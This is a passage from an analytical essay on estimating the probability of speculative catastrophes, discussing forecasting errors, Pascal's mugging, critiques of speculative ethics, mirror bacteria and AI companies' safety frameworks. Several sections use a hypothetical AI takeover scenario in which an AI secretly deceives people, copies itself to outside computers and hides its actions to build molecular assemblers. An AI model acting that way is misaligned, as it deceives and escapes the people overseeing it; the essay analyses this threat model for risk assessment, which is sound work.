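Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blames this kind of result partly on people's failure to update on the success of earlier steps when estimating later ones. Once Trump had won several early contests, his chances in the later ones were better than they had looked at the start. Similarly, an AI that has secretly built a first assembler has shown that it can deceive people and get difficult physical work right, so it is more likely to succeed at later steps. If the five steps each have a probability of 0.8 and one underlying ability decides them all, they succeed or fail together, and the probability of all five is 0.8 instead of 0.33.

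A list of stages can also include one that the outcome doesn't need. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Similarly, requiring the AI to find a gullible human helper would add an unnecessary step if a laboratory already let software control its robots.

Yudkowsky also worries that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 1. Suppose a step has a probability of 0.8, and a sceptic divides it into four smaller ones. Each would need a probability of about 0.95 to keep the total the same. If the assessor gives each a reasonable-sounding 0.8, the total drops to 0.41, even though the original step is no less likely than before.

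Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way. Readers objected that the multiplication rule is true, so any error must be in the list of stages or in the numbers. One reader recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The readers have the better case, because the usual alternative is to rely on an overall impression of the story, which misled the forecasters who read about Poland. The assessor can guard against both mistakes by estimating the scenario's probability once in two or three large steps and again in ten small ones. If the answers differ a lot, some of the numbers are wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that long lists of alternative routes need the same caution.

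### When a range or no number is better

Whether a rough estimate is good enough depends on the decision. The harbour town's wall costs $1 million a year and prevents two-thirds of a $300 million loss, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a flood is above 1 in 200. If the engineers put that chance between 1 in 150 and 1 in 50, the town should build the wall and doesn't need a more exact estimate. If they put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, they should report the whole range, because a single estimate of 1 in 100 would hide the possibility that the wall costs more than it saves.

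A range can also describe uncertainty that an average hides. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but says that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. To see why, imagine three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on some fact nobody knows (invented numbers). Each step averages 0.5, so the average risk is 0.125. But the actual risk depends on the facts:

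- There is a 1 in 8 chance that all three facts are unfavourable, and the risk is then 0.73.
- There is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one is favourable, and the risk is then 0.08 or less.

For a single decision that has to be made today, the average is still the right number to multiply by the harm. The spread shows how much the assessor could gain by finding out the facts first. The average also depends on the three facts being unrelated. If one fact settles all three steps, the risk is equally likely to be 0.73 or 0.001, and the average rises to 0.36.

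Some people would give no number. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize "pseudo-quantification", meaning speculation that looks rigorous because it has a number attached. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that data are little help because extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe today's AI and not the kind people fear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, also finds that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios.

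*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numbers make forecasters accountable because others can check who is usually right. That works well for forecasts about next year, but nobody will be able to score a forecast of human extinction. A better reason, given in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that some decisions can't wait. Doing nothing is also a choice, and people who have to choose will use some probability whether or not they write it down.

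Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest where a range covers nearly everything between 0 and 1. In the invented table above, the assessor could omit the probability that the AI can develop assemblers within two years, and report that, if it can, the remaining three steps have a combined probability of 0.12. Readers can then use their own judgment for the step that nobody knows how to estimate.

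### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every probability in this section so far assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to drop that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first product covers the cases in which the argument is right, and the second covers those in which it has a flaw.

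Suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The assessor thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious mistake, and that the risk would be one in a hundred if it did. The first product is still about 10⁻⁹, but the second is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

so the risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times higher than the report says. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A more careful calculation that gave 10⁻¹² would not change the answer, whereas a second, independent argument would, because both arguments would then have to be wrong.

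The formula lowers very high probabilities in the same way. Suppose someone argues that a hostile superintelligence would win with a probability of 0.99. The assessor thinks the argument has a 0.3 chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 0.05 without it. The result is

0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.71

Even if the assessor had no idea what to believe without the argument, the probability would still lie between 0.69 and 0.99. With the same ignorance in the first example, it could be anywhere from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The formula therefore gives much firmer answers for arguments that something is dangerous than for arguments that it is safe.

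To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the real rate of flaws is higher. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking the calculation, the model and the underlying theory for flaws. The calculation may contain a slip, like the mixed-up units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The model may leave something out. The theory may be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it.

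The theory behind diamond mechanosynthesis is quantum mechanics, which is about as secure as a theory can be, but the model is the weak point. The germanium tool that mostly failed in the 2004 simulation succeeded in a 2006 simulation, so an assessor can't reasonably put the chance that the model is inadequate as low as one in a thousand.

### Collider reviews and the Castle Bravo test

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York began operating, physicists had to assess a risk to the whole planet. Some people worried that the collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, yet stars still exist. One influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year.

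Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw. Five years after the collider started, the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone alive to check must live on a planet that survived, however rare such planets are. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was less than 10⁻¹² per year. The flaw therefore did not mean that the collider was dangerous, but the experts had relied on the flawed version for years.

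The review of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used a better method. It argued that any black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they would keep an electric charge, and the ones that cosmic rays have long been making would already have done harm. Even if they lost their charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the cases in which the earlier ones are wrong, which lowers P(not A).

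Ord and colleagues still thought the review needed more work. Suppose people would accept the experiment if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the review had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued that it was. The 1,000 is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on the unexamined part of the formula.

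*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole review, spoke at a conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number can follow from the argument, but no one should be that confident in the conclusion, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is vastly larger.

The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, according to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026). They had assumed that one ingredient would stay inert, but it supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Ord and colleagues give the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the result was nearly twice the upper limit. The range accounted for uncertainty within the designers' model but not for the chance that the model had left out a reaction.

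Nielsen adds that in 1946 physicists correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. An assessor can't work out an error rate from one success and one failure, but Castle Bravo shows that good scientists with a strong reason to be careful can leave out something important.

### The record of forecasts about unbuilt technology

A track record would be a better basis for P(not A), and people have tried to assemble one. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke made correct calculations about machines nobody could yet build. Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel, unlike gunpowder, could lift a rocket into space. Clarke worked out that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and television almost everywhere on Earth.

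Feynman's claim that a speck of dust could hold all the world's books has held up as a statement about what physics allows, though by the figures in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* the speck would store information about 6,300 times as densely as a modern memory card. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the claim a good forecast, partly because few people in 1959 expected miniaturisation to go nearly so far.

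The best-known failed forecast is Yudkowsky's. In 1999, aged about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by about 2010 and thought it would probably kill everyone. Two years later his research group predicted that its own AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but described this as only a guess. The Nanofactory Collaboration's roadmap, which had nanofactories on sale by 2030, is also far behind schedule.

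The successes in this list are mostly claims about what is possible, while the failures are mostly predicted dates. If that pattern is real, an assessor should trust exploratory engineering more on whether physics allows an assembler than on whether an AI could have one within two years. But the pattern may come from how people chose the examples. Epoch AI, for example, picked Tsiolkovsky and Clarke because they succeeded.

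The list of Yudkowsky's failures is no more representative. Its compiler later explained, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, that it contained the first examples that came to mind and that a fuller search would probably have found more favourable ones. Yudkowsky has asked people to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as someone else's work. The compiler replied that founding an organisation to stop an emerging technology from killing everyone is not a typical youthful mistake, and that the old prediction closely resembles the current one. A critic answered that people with cleaner records have usually avoided making big claims, so people who offer new ideas should be expected to have mixed records.

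A person's failed dramatic forecast is relevant evidence when an assessor is deciding how much to trust their probability, especially if they are making a similar forecast now. The critic is still right that a mixed record is a poor reason to ignore someone's ideas.

Hand-picked lists of successful or failed forecasts are weak evidence of how often forecasts come true. Suppose five of 100 technology forecasts came true. An admirer of futurism could write an essay about those five, and a critic could write one about five of the others. Both essays would look much the same if 95 had come true. Measuring the success rate requires choosing the forecasts before checking the results, for example by taking every prediction in a set of old books. Forecasts that are still open, like the space elevator, would need their own category.

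### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A risk analyst normally multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, as the harbour town did. With a large enough harm, this can lead to absurd conclusions. Imagine a stranger who demands $5 and threatens to kill 10¹⁵ people in another universe if you refuse. You put the chance that the threat is real at 10⁻¹², one in a trillion. The expected loss from refusing is

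10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ = 1,000 lives

so the calculation tells you to pay. If you still refuse, the stranger can add six zeros to the number of victims, and your doubts are unlikely to grow a millionfold in response. This is Pascal's mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is rational to act as if God exists because the possible reward is so great.

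Arguments about human extinction can have the same problem. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive is an expected loss of less than a hundredth of a life. If the analyst also counts 10¹⁶ possible future people (an invented number), the expected loss rises to 10,000 lives, and a scenario that hardly anyone believes in could outweigh most ordinary causes of death.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI risk as a whole. Whether it is fair for the assembler scenario depends on the scenario's probability, but even the lowest total in the invented table, 0.0004, is 400 million times larger than one in a trillion. The objection does apply to anyone who concedes that a scenario is extremely unlikely and then argues that the stakes make this irrelevant.

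Ignoring any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion, is a simple remedy, but it makes the result depend on how the analyst divides up the danger. If a thousand separate scenarios each have a probability of one in two billion, the analyst ignores every one of them, although together they have a probability of about one in two million. This is another form of the splitting problem that Yudkowsky complained about.

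In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) proposes a more careful rule based on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some. Neither saving one life for certain nor a one-in-ten chance of saving twenty dominates the other, because the first gives a better chance of saving at least one life and the second gives a better chance of saving twenty.

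Now suppose that only the world's total number of survivors matters, and that for unrelated reasons nobody can predict this total to within 10,000. Saving one life slightly raises the chance that the total passes any given mark. The gamble saves two lives on average, so it raises that chance by about twice as much, provided that very high and very low totals are not too improbable. The gamble now dominates, so a rational person should take it.

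Paying the mugger $5, by contrast, has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of making any difference, so it can't raise the chance of passing any mark by more than that. Saving one life for certain raises it by roughly one in 10,000 for ordinary marks. Paying therefore doesn't dominate, however many victims the mugger adds. Tarsney's rule permits both refusing and paying. The probability below which the rule stops requiring action depends on how uncertain the rest of the world is, so the assessor has to estimate that uncertainty too.

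Ord and colleagues faced a related problem, because their formula leaves some chance that any action will cause disaster. No argument is reliable enough to prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for the pencil to do it, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. The same reasoning answers many Pascal's muggings, since a stranger with secret powers might just as well punish people who pay. But the assembler scenario specifies a mechanism and which actions would make it more likely, so the assessor still has to estimate the probability of each step.

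## Decide what the scenario may be used for

Even a reliable probability does not settle what to do about a scenario, because some actions are worthwhile at probabilities where others are a waste of money. Suppose the harbour town's engineers think the yearly chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000, but allow one chance in ten that some feature of the seabed makes it 1 in 50 (invented numbers). The average is then

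0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029

and the wall, which stops two floods in three, would save about $580,000 a year. It costs $1 million a year, so the town should not build it. But if a survey found the dangerous seabed, the wall would save $4 million a year, a gain of $3 million after paying for it. One chance in ten of that gain is worth about $300,000 a year, so the town should pay for the survey unless it is very expensive. The flood scenario is good enough to justify a survey but not a wall.

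People use AI scenarios to explore possibilities, choose research, set safety thresholds, persuade the public and make law. Exploring possibilities is the least demanding use, because the scenario only has to be clear enough to discuss. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which people listed ways that medical AI could do harm. In the control group, three of 17 categories of harm accounted for 79% of the answers. People who read speculative stories gave more varied answers, and people who also discussed the stories gave the most varied. Shannon entropy, the measure of variety, rose from 2.33 to 2.93 and then 3.70, which is equivalent to going from about 5 equally common categories to 8 and then 13. The experiment did not test whether the extra harms were likely, so it supports using stories to list harms but not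 to rank them.

The other uses require more. A research project needs an answerable question whose answer would change what people do. A safety threshold, the level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, needs something to measure. Campaigners have to consider what listeners will remember, because listeners may mistake a vivid example for a prediction. Lawmakers need the best evidence, because a law also burdens people who doubt the scenario. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School similarly argues that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations.

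### Nordmann's objection

People can start using a scenario for a different purpose without noticing. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007), a critique of ethical writing about nanotechnology, calls this the "if and then" syndrome. The first half of a sentence supposes that a technology is possible, the second half draws a consequence that needs attention now, and by the end the reader has forgotten the "if". One of Nordmann's examples is that if people could achieve molecular manufacturing within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies.

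His clearest example is about ageing. If doctors could ever stop people from ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without the condition, the argument becomes that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. It is just as easy to drop the condition from the assembler scenario. "If an AI could build assemblers in a week, nobody would get a warning" is reasonable. "Nobody will get a warning, so governments must act this year" leaves out the condition, so it isn't a good reason for governments to act this year, though there may be others.

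Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not waste it on implausible futures. He thought ethicists were discussing machines that read thoughts while neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods.

Nordmann accused Bostrom of shifting the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom had written that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that a lack of certainty does not make two possibilities equally likely. He was right about that, but Bostrom had only asked people to consider the possibility, and AI has since advanced much further than Nordmann's tone suggested it would.

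Another prediction that Nordmann doubted turned out to be partly right. According to the minutes of a workshop, paralysed patients could spell through a brain interface at 40 bits a minute, up from 2 bits in 2002, and at this rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The predicted date was too early, but it would also have been a mistake to ignore the prospect altogether.

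Nordmann does not want to ban speculation. He thinks visions of molecular manufacturing are harmless when a society uses them to reflect on itself, and he accepts that a scenario deserves scrutiny when it is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding. Superintelligence clearly meets that test, because several companies are openly spending large sums to build it. The case for scrutinizing assemblers is weaker, because CBN's published work is still far from a self-copying machine.

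Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, add that ethical debate can promote the technology being debated. They observe that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it, because the discussion made their promises more credible. They recommend holding people to account for the quality of their predictions, and examining particular technologies, such as antibacterial surfaces, instead of "nanotechnology" in general. Both suggestions would improve the assembler debate, where forecasters rarely face consequences for being wrong and "nanotechnology" can mean either a coating or a machine that could consume the biosphere.

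### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, who disagree with her, summarize her argument in *Speculative Ethics*. Some speculative possibilities could do great harm or great good, and people ought to find out which ones, so that they can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones. They therefore ought to consider the ethics of future possibilities. Otherwise science would develop without moral guidance, and ethicists would only deal with problems that had already arrived.

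King and colleagues object that this argument would require ethicists to examine infinitely many unlikely possibilities to find the few that deserve attention. They argue that ethicists should instead focus on the most important and most likely possibilities.

This objection is weaker than it looks. A nurse in an emergency department decides which patients to treat first before fully examining any of them, and a quick estimate of likelihood and harm can similarly help decide which scenarios to examine first. Ranking possibilities by both importance and likelihood is also close to what Roache wants. The remaining disagreement is about how unlikely a possibility can be before its importance no longer makes up for it.

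Roache cited a lawsuit over the danger that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole as evidence that people take very unlikely disasters seriously. King and colleagues answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously. But physicists also took it seriously enough to review it, and the review cost very little compared with the collider. King and colleagues argue more convincingly against what they call doomsday arguments, which demand a ban on any activity with a non-zero chance of catastrophe. Such a rule would ban all chemical synthesis, because nobody can prove that a new compound will not destroy the ozone layer.

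Roache's other example is a child trapped in a cave. People send a rescue team even when the child has probably died, because even a small chance of saving a life is worth the effort. This is a fair defence of acting on low probabilities, but the rescuers know that there is a child, which cave to search and how to search it. Someone who wants to prevent an assembler attack knows none of the equivalent facts.

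Speculation has a mixed record too. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions. Its leader, Francis Collins, predicted in 1999 that by 2010 doctors would prescribe preventive drugs based on a patient's genes, but this had not happened on the scale he expected. King and colleagues still judge the ethical work a success, because it helped people write guidelines and laws on issues such as how employers and insurers use genetic information. Genetic tests already existed, so lawmakers could see what employers might do with them.

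The grey goo scenario had worse results. King and colleagues think it probably took up attention that ethicists could have given to the toxicity of nanomaterials. The public stayed afraid long after specialists had moved on, and some environmental groups apparently exploited the fear. In 2004 Drexler complained that the old scenario was interfering with research and said he wanted to "clean up the mess". The public has already heard one assembler scenario, and its main effect was to make people afraid of a field that mostly makes coatings and particles.

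### The same objection applied to AI

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, compare superintelligence to the Siberian tiger. People care more about saving tigers than endangered blind mole-rats, and worry more about Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, than about climate change. Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, meaning new evidence about the danger, from extrinsic causes, such as a good film. They accept that ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, but think films explain some of the increase in worry.

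Agar and Vilaça explicitly don't try to estimate how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is, so they cannot show that people worry too much about it. A film might have raised the public's worry from far too little to somewhat too little. Their paper gives an example of this, *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change causes a sudden ice age. Climate scientists do not take the plot seriously, but a referee suggested to them that the film had helped bring concern about the climate closer to the right level.

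People persuaded by a doubtful story may stop being concerned when they hear the objections, as some listeners did when Alice's boilers turned out to be sound. Anyone who finds the assembler story doubtful but useful, and is tempted to follow that example, runs the same risk.

Agar and Vilaça recommend "imagination insurance", which means listing as many ways for humanity to die out as possible, with contributions from people of many cultures, before deciding how much to worry about each. Travel insurers similarly list lost luggage as well as kidnapping. This is a good way to use scenarios for exploration, and the list would include molecular assemblers. How much to worry about each entry would depend on the evidence for it.

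Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's critique to AI. They searched two academic databases for work on AI as an existential risk and read the 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. They found many bold claims with little support, frequent comparisons between AI and human minds, and little about infrastructure, institutions or the power of large companies. They want people to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on the conditions it would require.

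An assessor can agree with that advice, since the AI-run chip plants and power grids discussed earlier are such conditions. But Bareis and colleagues searched only peer-reviewed papers, which left out most of the argument. They note an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and nearly all of the detailed exchanges about assemblers took place on blogs and forums.

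*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) traces AI speculation to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of technology companies. It accepts fiction as a source of metaphors for thought experiments, but not of valid forecasts. The history of an idea cannot show that the idea is false. Clarke, for example, wrote science fiction and was right about satellites. But an idea's history is a reason to check it carefully, particularly when the people spreading it profit from it.

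### Is worry a fixed pool?

Much of the case against speculative scenarios depends on the claim that they crowd out other concerns. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in work on climate change that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger means less about others. Researchers have tested this, and the COVID-19 pandemic was a good opportunity because it introduced a large new worry almost overnight.

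Sisco, Constantino and colleagues compared attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), and found little sign that their concern about the climate had fallen. A Twitter study by political scientists at Stony Brook University did find that the pandemic had pushed climate change aside, according to WRVO's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022). Tweets are closer to a measure of attention than of worry, so this finding is consistent with the 2023 study.

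Other tests have had mixed results, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025) review in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*. Recessions seem to have reduced concern about the climate in Britain and the United States. During the pandemic, concern fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. In one large survey experiment, merely mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies.

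*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most direct test for AI, three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants considered those harms more likely than catastrophe and more within AI's capability.

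There was one contrary result. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people, and was probably due to chance, since the researchers were testing dozens of hypotheses.

Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said just after reading five headlines, not how ministries assign staff or foundations award grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators. Institutions do have fixed resources, since an inspector who spends Monday on one danger cannot spend it on another, but stories may not decide where the inspector goes. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies work on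 the harms that existing law obliges them to address, and that academics follow industry's priorities because industry has the money and computers.

The time and attention the scenario takes up also matter. As an invented example, if one person on a safety team of 20 studied the assembler scenario for a week each year, this would use about a thousandth of the team's time. If a parliament spent its only AI hearing of the year on assemblers, it would have no hearing left for other AI topics. Critics who call the scenario a distraction therefore have a stronger case when it takes up a scarce place, such as a hearing or a front page, than when a few specialists study it.

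### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror-image bacteria are a recent example of a danger that does not exist yet but has entered serious planning. Many molecules in living things could come in two forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth almost always uses the same one. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite form of each. The fear is that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the microbes and viruses that normally keep bacteria in check could not attack it, so it might infect people, animals and plants and spread without limit.

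Scientists raised the danger in the journal *Science* in 1992. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that research funders still found mirror cells an attractive goal, and that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group that hoped to build them. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, accompanied by a 299-page technical report.

The mirror life warning came from scientists in nine countries, including experts in immunology, plant disease, ecology, evolution and biosecurity, according to JCVI, a genetics research institute. They relied mostly on existing experiments and established biology, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains, and several of them had previously wanted to create mirror organisms. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of the four leaders of the 2019 project. A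 warning from people who conclude that their own goal is too dangerous is stronger evidence than one from longstanding opponents.

They also estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They wanted funders to commit not to support work on mirror life, and scientists to pause it while people discussed what to do (American Association of Immunologists [AAI], 2025). They were not asking anyone to stop making individual mirror molecules, which are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly.

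Since then several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. A statement signed at a biotechnology conference in 2025 opposed creating it unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In July 2026 the policy research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from making it. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the reasoning that there may be few reliable warning signs and that it may be too late to contain the first organism once it exists.

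Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* describes the result as a moratorium that has held. Ireland is more cautious, quoting a biosecurity expert, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed one. The restraint is therefore voluntary, though those who issued the warning do not think anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line, because some components that would bring a mirror cell closer would also make medicines easier to produce.

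The danger is also uncertain. According to KZ24 News's *The danger of mirror life* (2026, in Russian), British scientific advisers think a mirror structure might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. Fady's organisation has listed experiments that would test such questions without moving closer to creating mirror life.

The mirror bacterium resembles the assembler in several ways. Both would copy themselves, neither exists, and the worst case for each is the end of most life on Earth. But the case for the bacterium is much better supported:

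- An ordinary bacterium already works, and chemistry treats left-handed and right-handed molecules almost exactly alike, so a complete mirror copy ought to work too. Nobody has a working dry assembler to copy.
- Researchers can test parts of the danger separately, for example by exposing immune cells to harmless mirror molecules.
- The main request is cheap, because it affects a few laboratories and one narrow goal.

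The warning also withstands Nordmann's criticisms. It presents the organism as hypothetical, includes an estimate of when it might exist, and addresses research that was being funded.

Mint lists five conditions that made the restraint possible. Experts agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had gone into mirror cells, few scientists were involved, no government had tied its competitive position to mirror cells, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. Assembler research fails the first condition, since even specialists disagree about whether a dry self-copying machine could survive outdoors. The AI race fails at least the second, third and fourth.

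### Where planning stops

Nuclear engineers use the formal term "design-basis accident" for an accident that a power station must withstand without endangering the public. The usual example is the sudden, complete break of the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. Engineers assume this break, calculate how fast the water escapes, and choose emergency pumps powerful enough to replace it. Accidents that regulators consider too unlikely to include are beyond the design basis, and the station does not have to be built to withstand them.

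European nuclear regulators commonly set the limit for natural hazards at the earthquake or flood expected once in 10,000 years. There are more than 400 reactors in the world. If each had a separate 1 in 10,000 chance every year of an event exceeding its limit, such an event would happen at one of them about every 25 years.

The rule has failed in two ways. The plant at Three Mile Island was prepared for a huge leak, but in 1979 a valve stuck open and caused a small one. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. At Fukushima in 2011, the station was protected against waves of 5.7 metres, and the tsunami reached about 14 metres. Three years earlier, the owner's engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company treated the figure as hypothetical and asked an engineering society to study the method.

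Regulators responded to Fukushima partly by requiring equipment that works whatever the cause of the accident, such as portable pumps and generators stored away from the reactor. This equipment can help even if designers fail to predict the next tsunami.

An AI developer could adopt the same two levels by designing its safeguards to withstand a written list of scenarios and adding cheap, general protections for everything else. It could not copy the 10,000-year figure, because nobody has frequencies for events that have never happened. The invented estimates in the previous section ranged from 0.0004 to 0.42 for a single scenario, so that scenario could fall on either side of almost any limit. The developer therefore needs another way to decide which scenarios go on the list.

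### What AI companies plan for

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and describe how the company will respond when a model reaches them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. Anthropic's policy has covered weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind's covers similar capabilities and, since September 2025, harmful manipulation. None of these frameworks has included a threshold for molecular assemblers.

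Under OpenAI's framework, a capability belongs on the main list if someone can identify a plausible route from it to harm, tests can measure it, the harm would be severe, AI adds something that people could not already do, and the harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. Assemblers would easily satisfy the last three conditions. The whole dispute is about whether there is a plausible route. Measurement is the biggest obstacle, because no test can show how close a model is to designing an assembler when nobody knows what the design would look like.

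A developer could measure some of the abilities the scenario requires, such as designing proteins that work together, directing a laboratory without supervision, or deceiving a supplier. High scores would be worrying for other reasons too, so the developer could test for them without taking a position on assemblers.

The International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a similar scope. Its 2026 edition covers misuse, malfunctions including loss of control, and wider effects on society, but does not include assemblers among the risks. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) says the safety report describes scams, fraud, blackmail and some cyber misuse as already happening, but warns that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. A scenario without good statistics can therefore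 still deserve a place in planning, provided that people can point to real cases.

The assembler scenario fits in these documents under loss of control, even without molecular assembly. A developer that prevents a model from copying itself to outside computers or hiding its actions blocks Yudkowsky's scenario at its start, whatever machines would have come later.

Many people who work on AI safety expect biological and cyber dangers to arrive well before anything like an assembler, mostly because of the factors that determine how long an invention takes. A cyberattack needs software and a target, so an AI can try thousands of times a day, and AI systems have already found large numbers of flaws in widely used programs. Disease-causing organisms already copy themselves, so an attacker would not have to invent self-copying. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to new models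 because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

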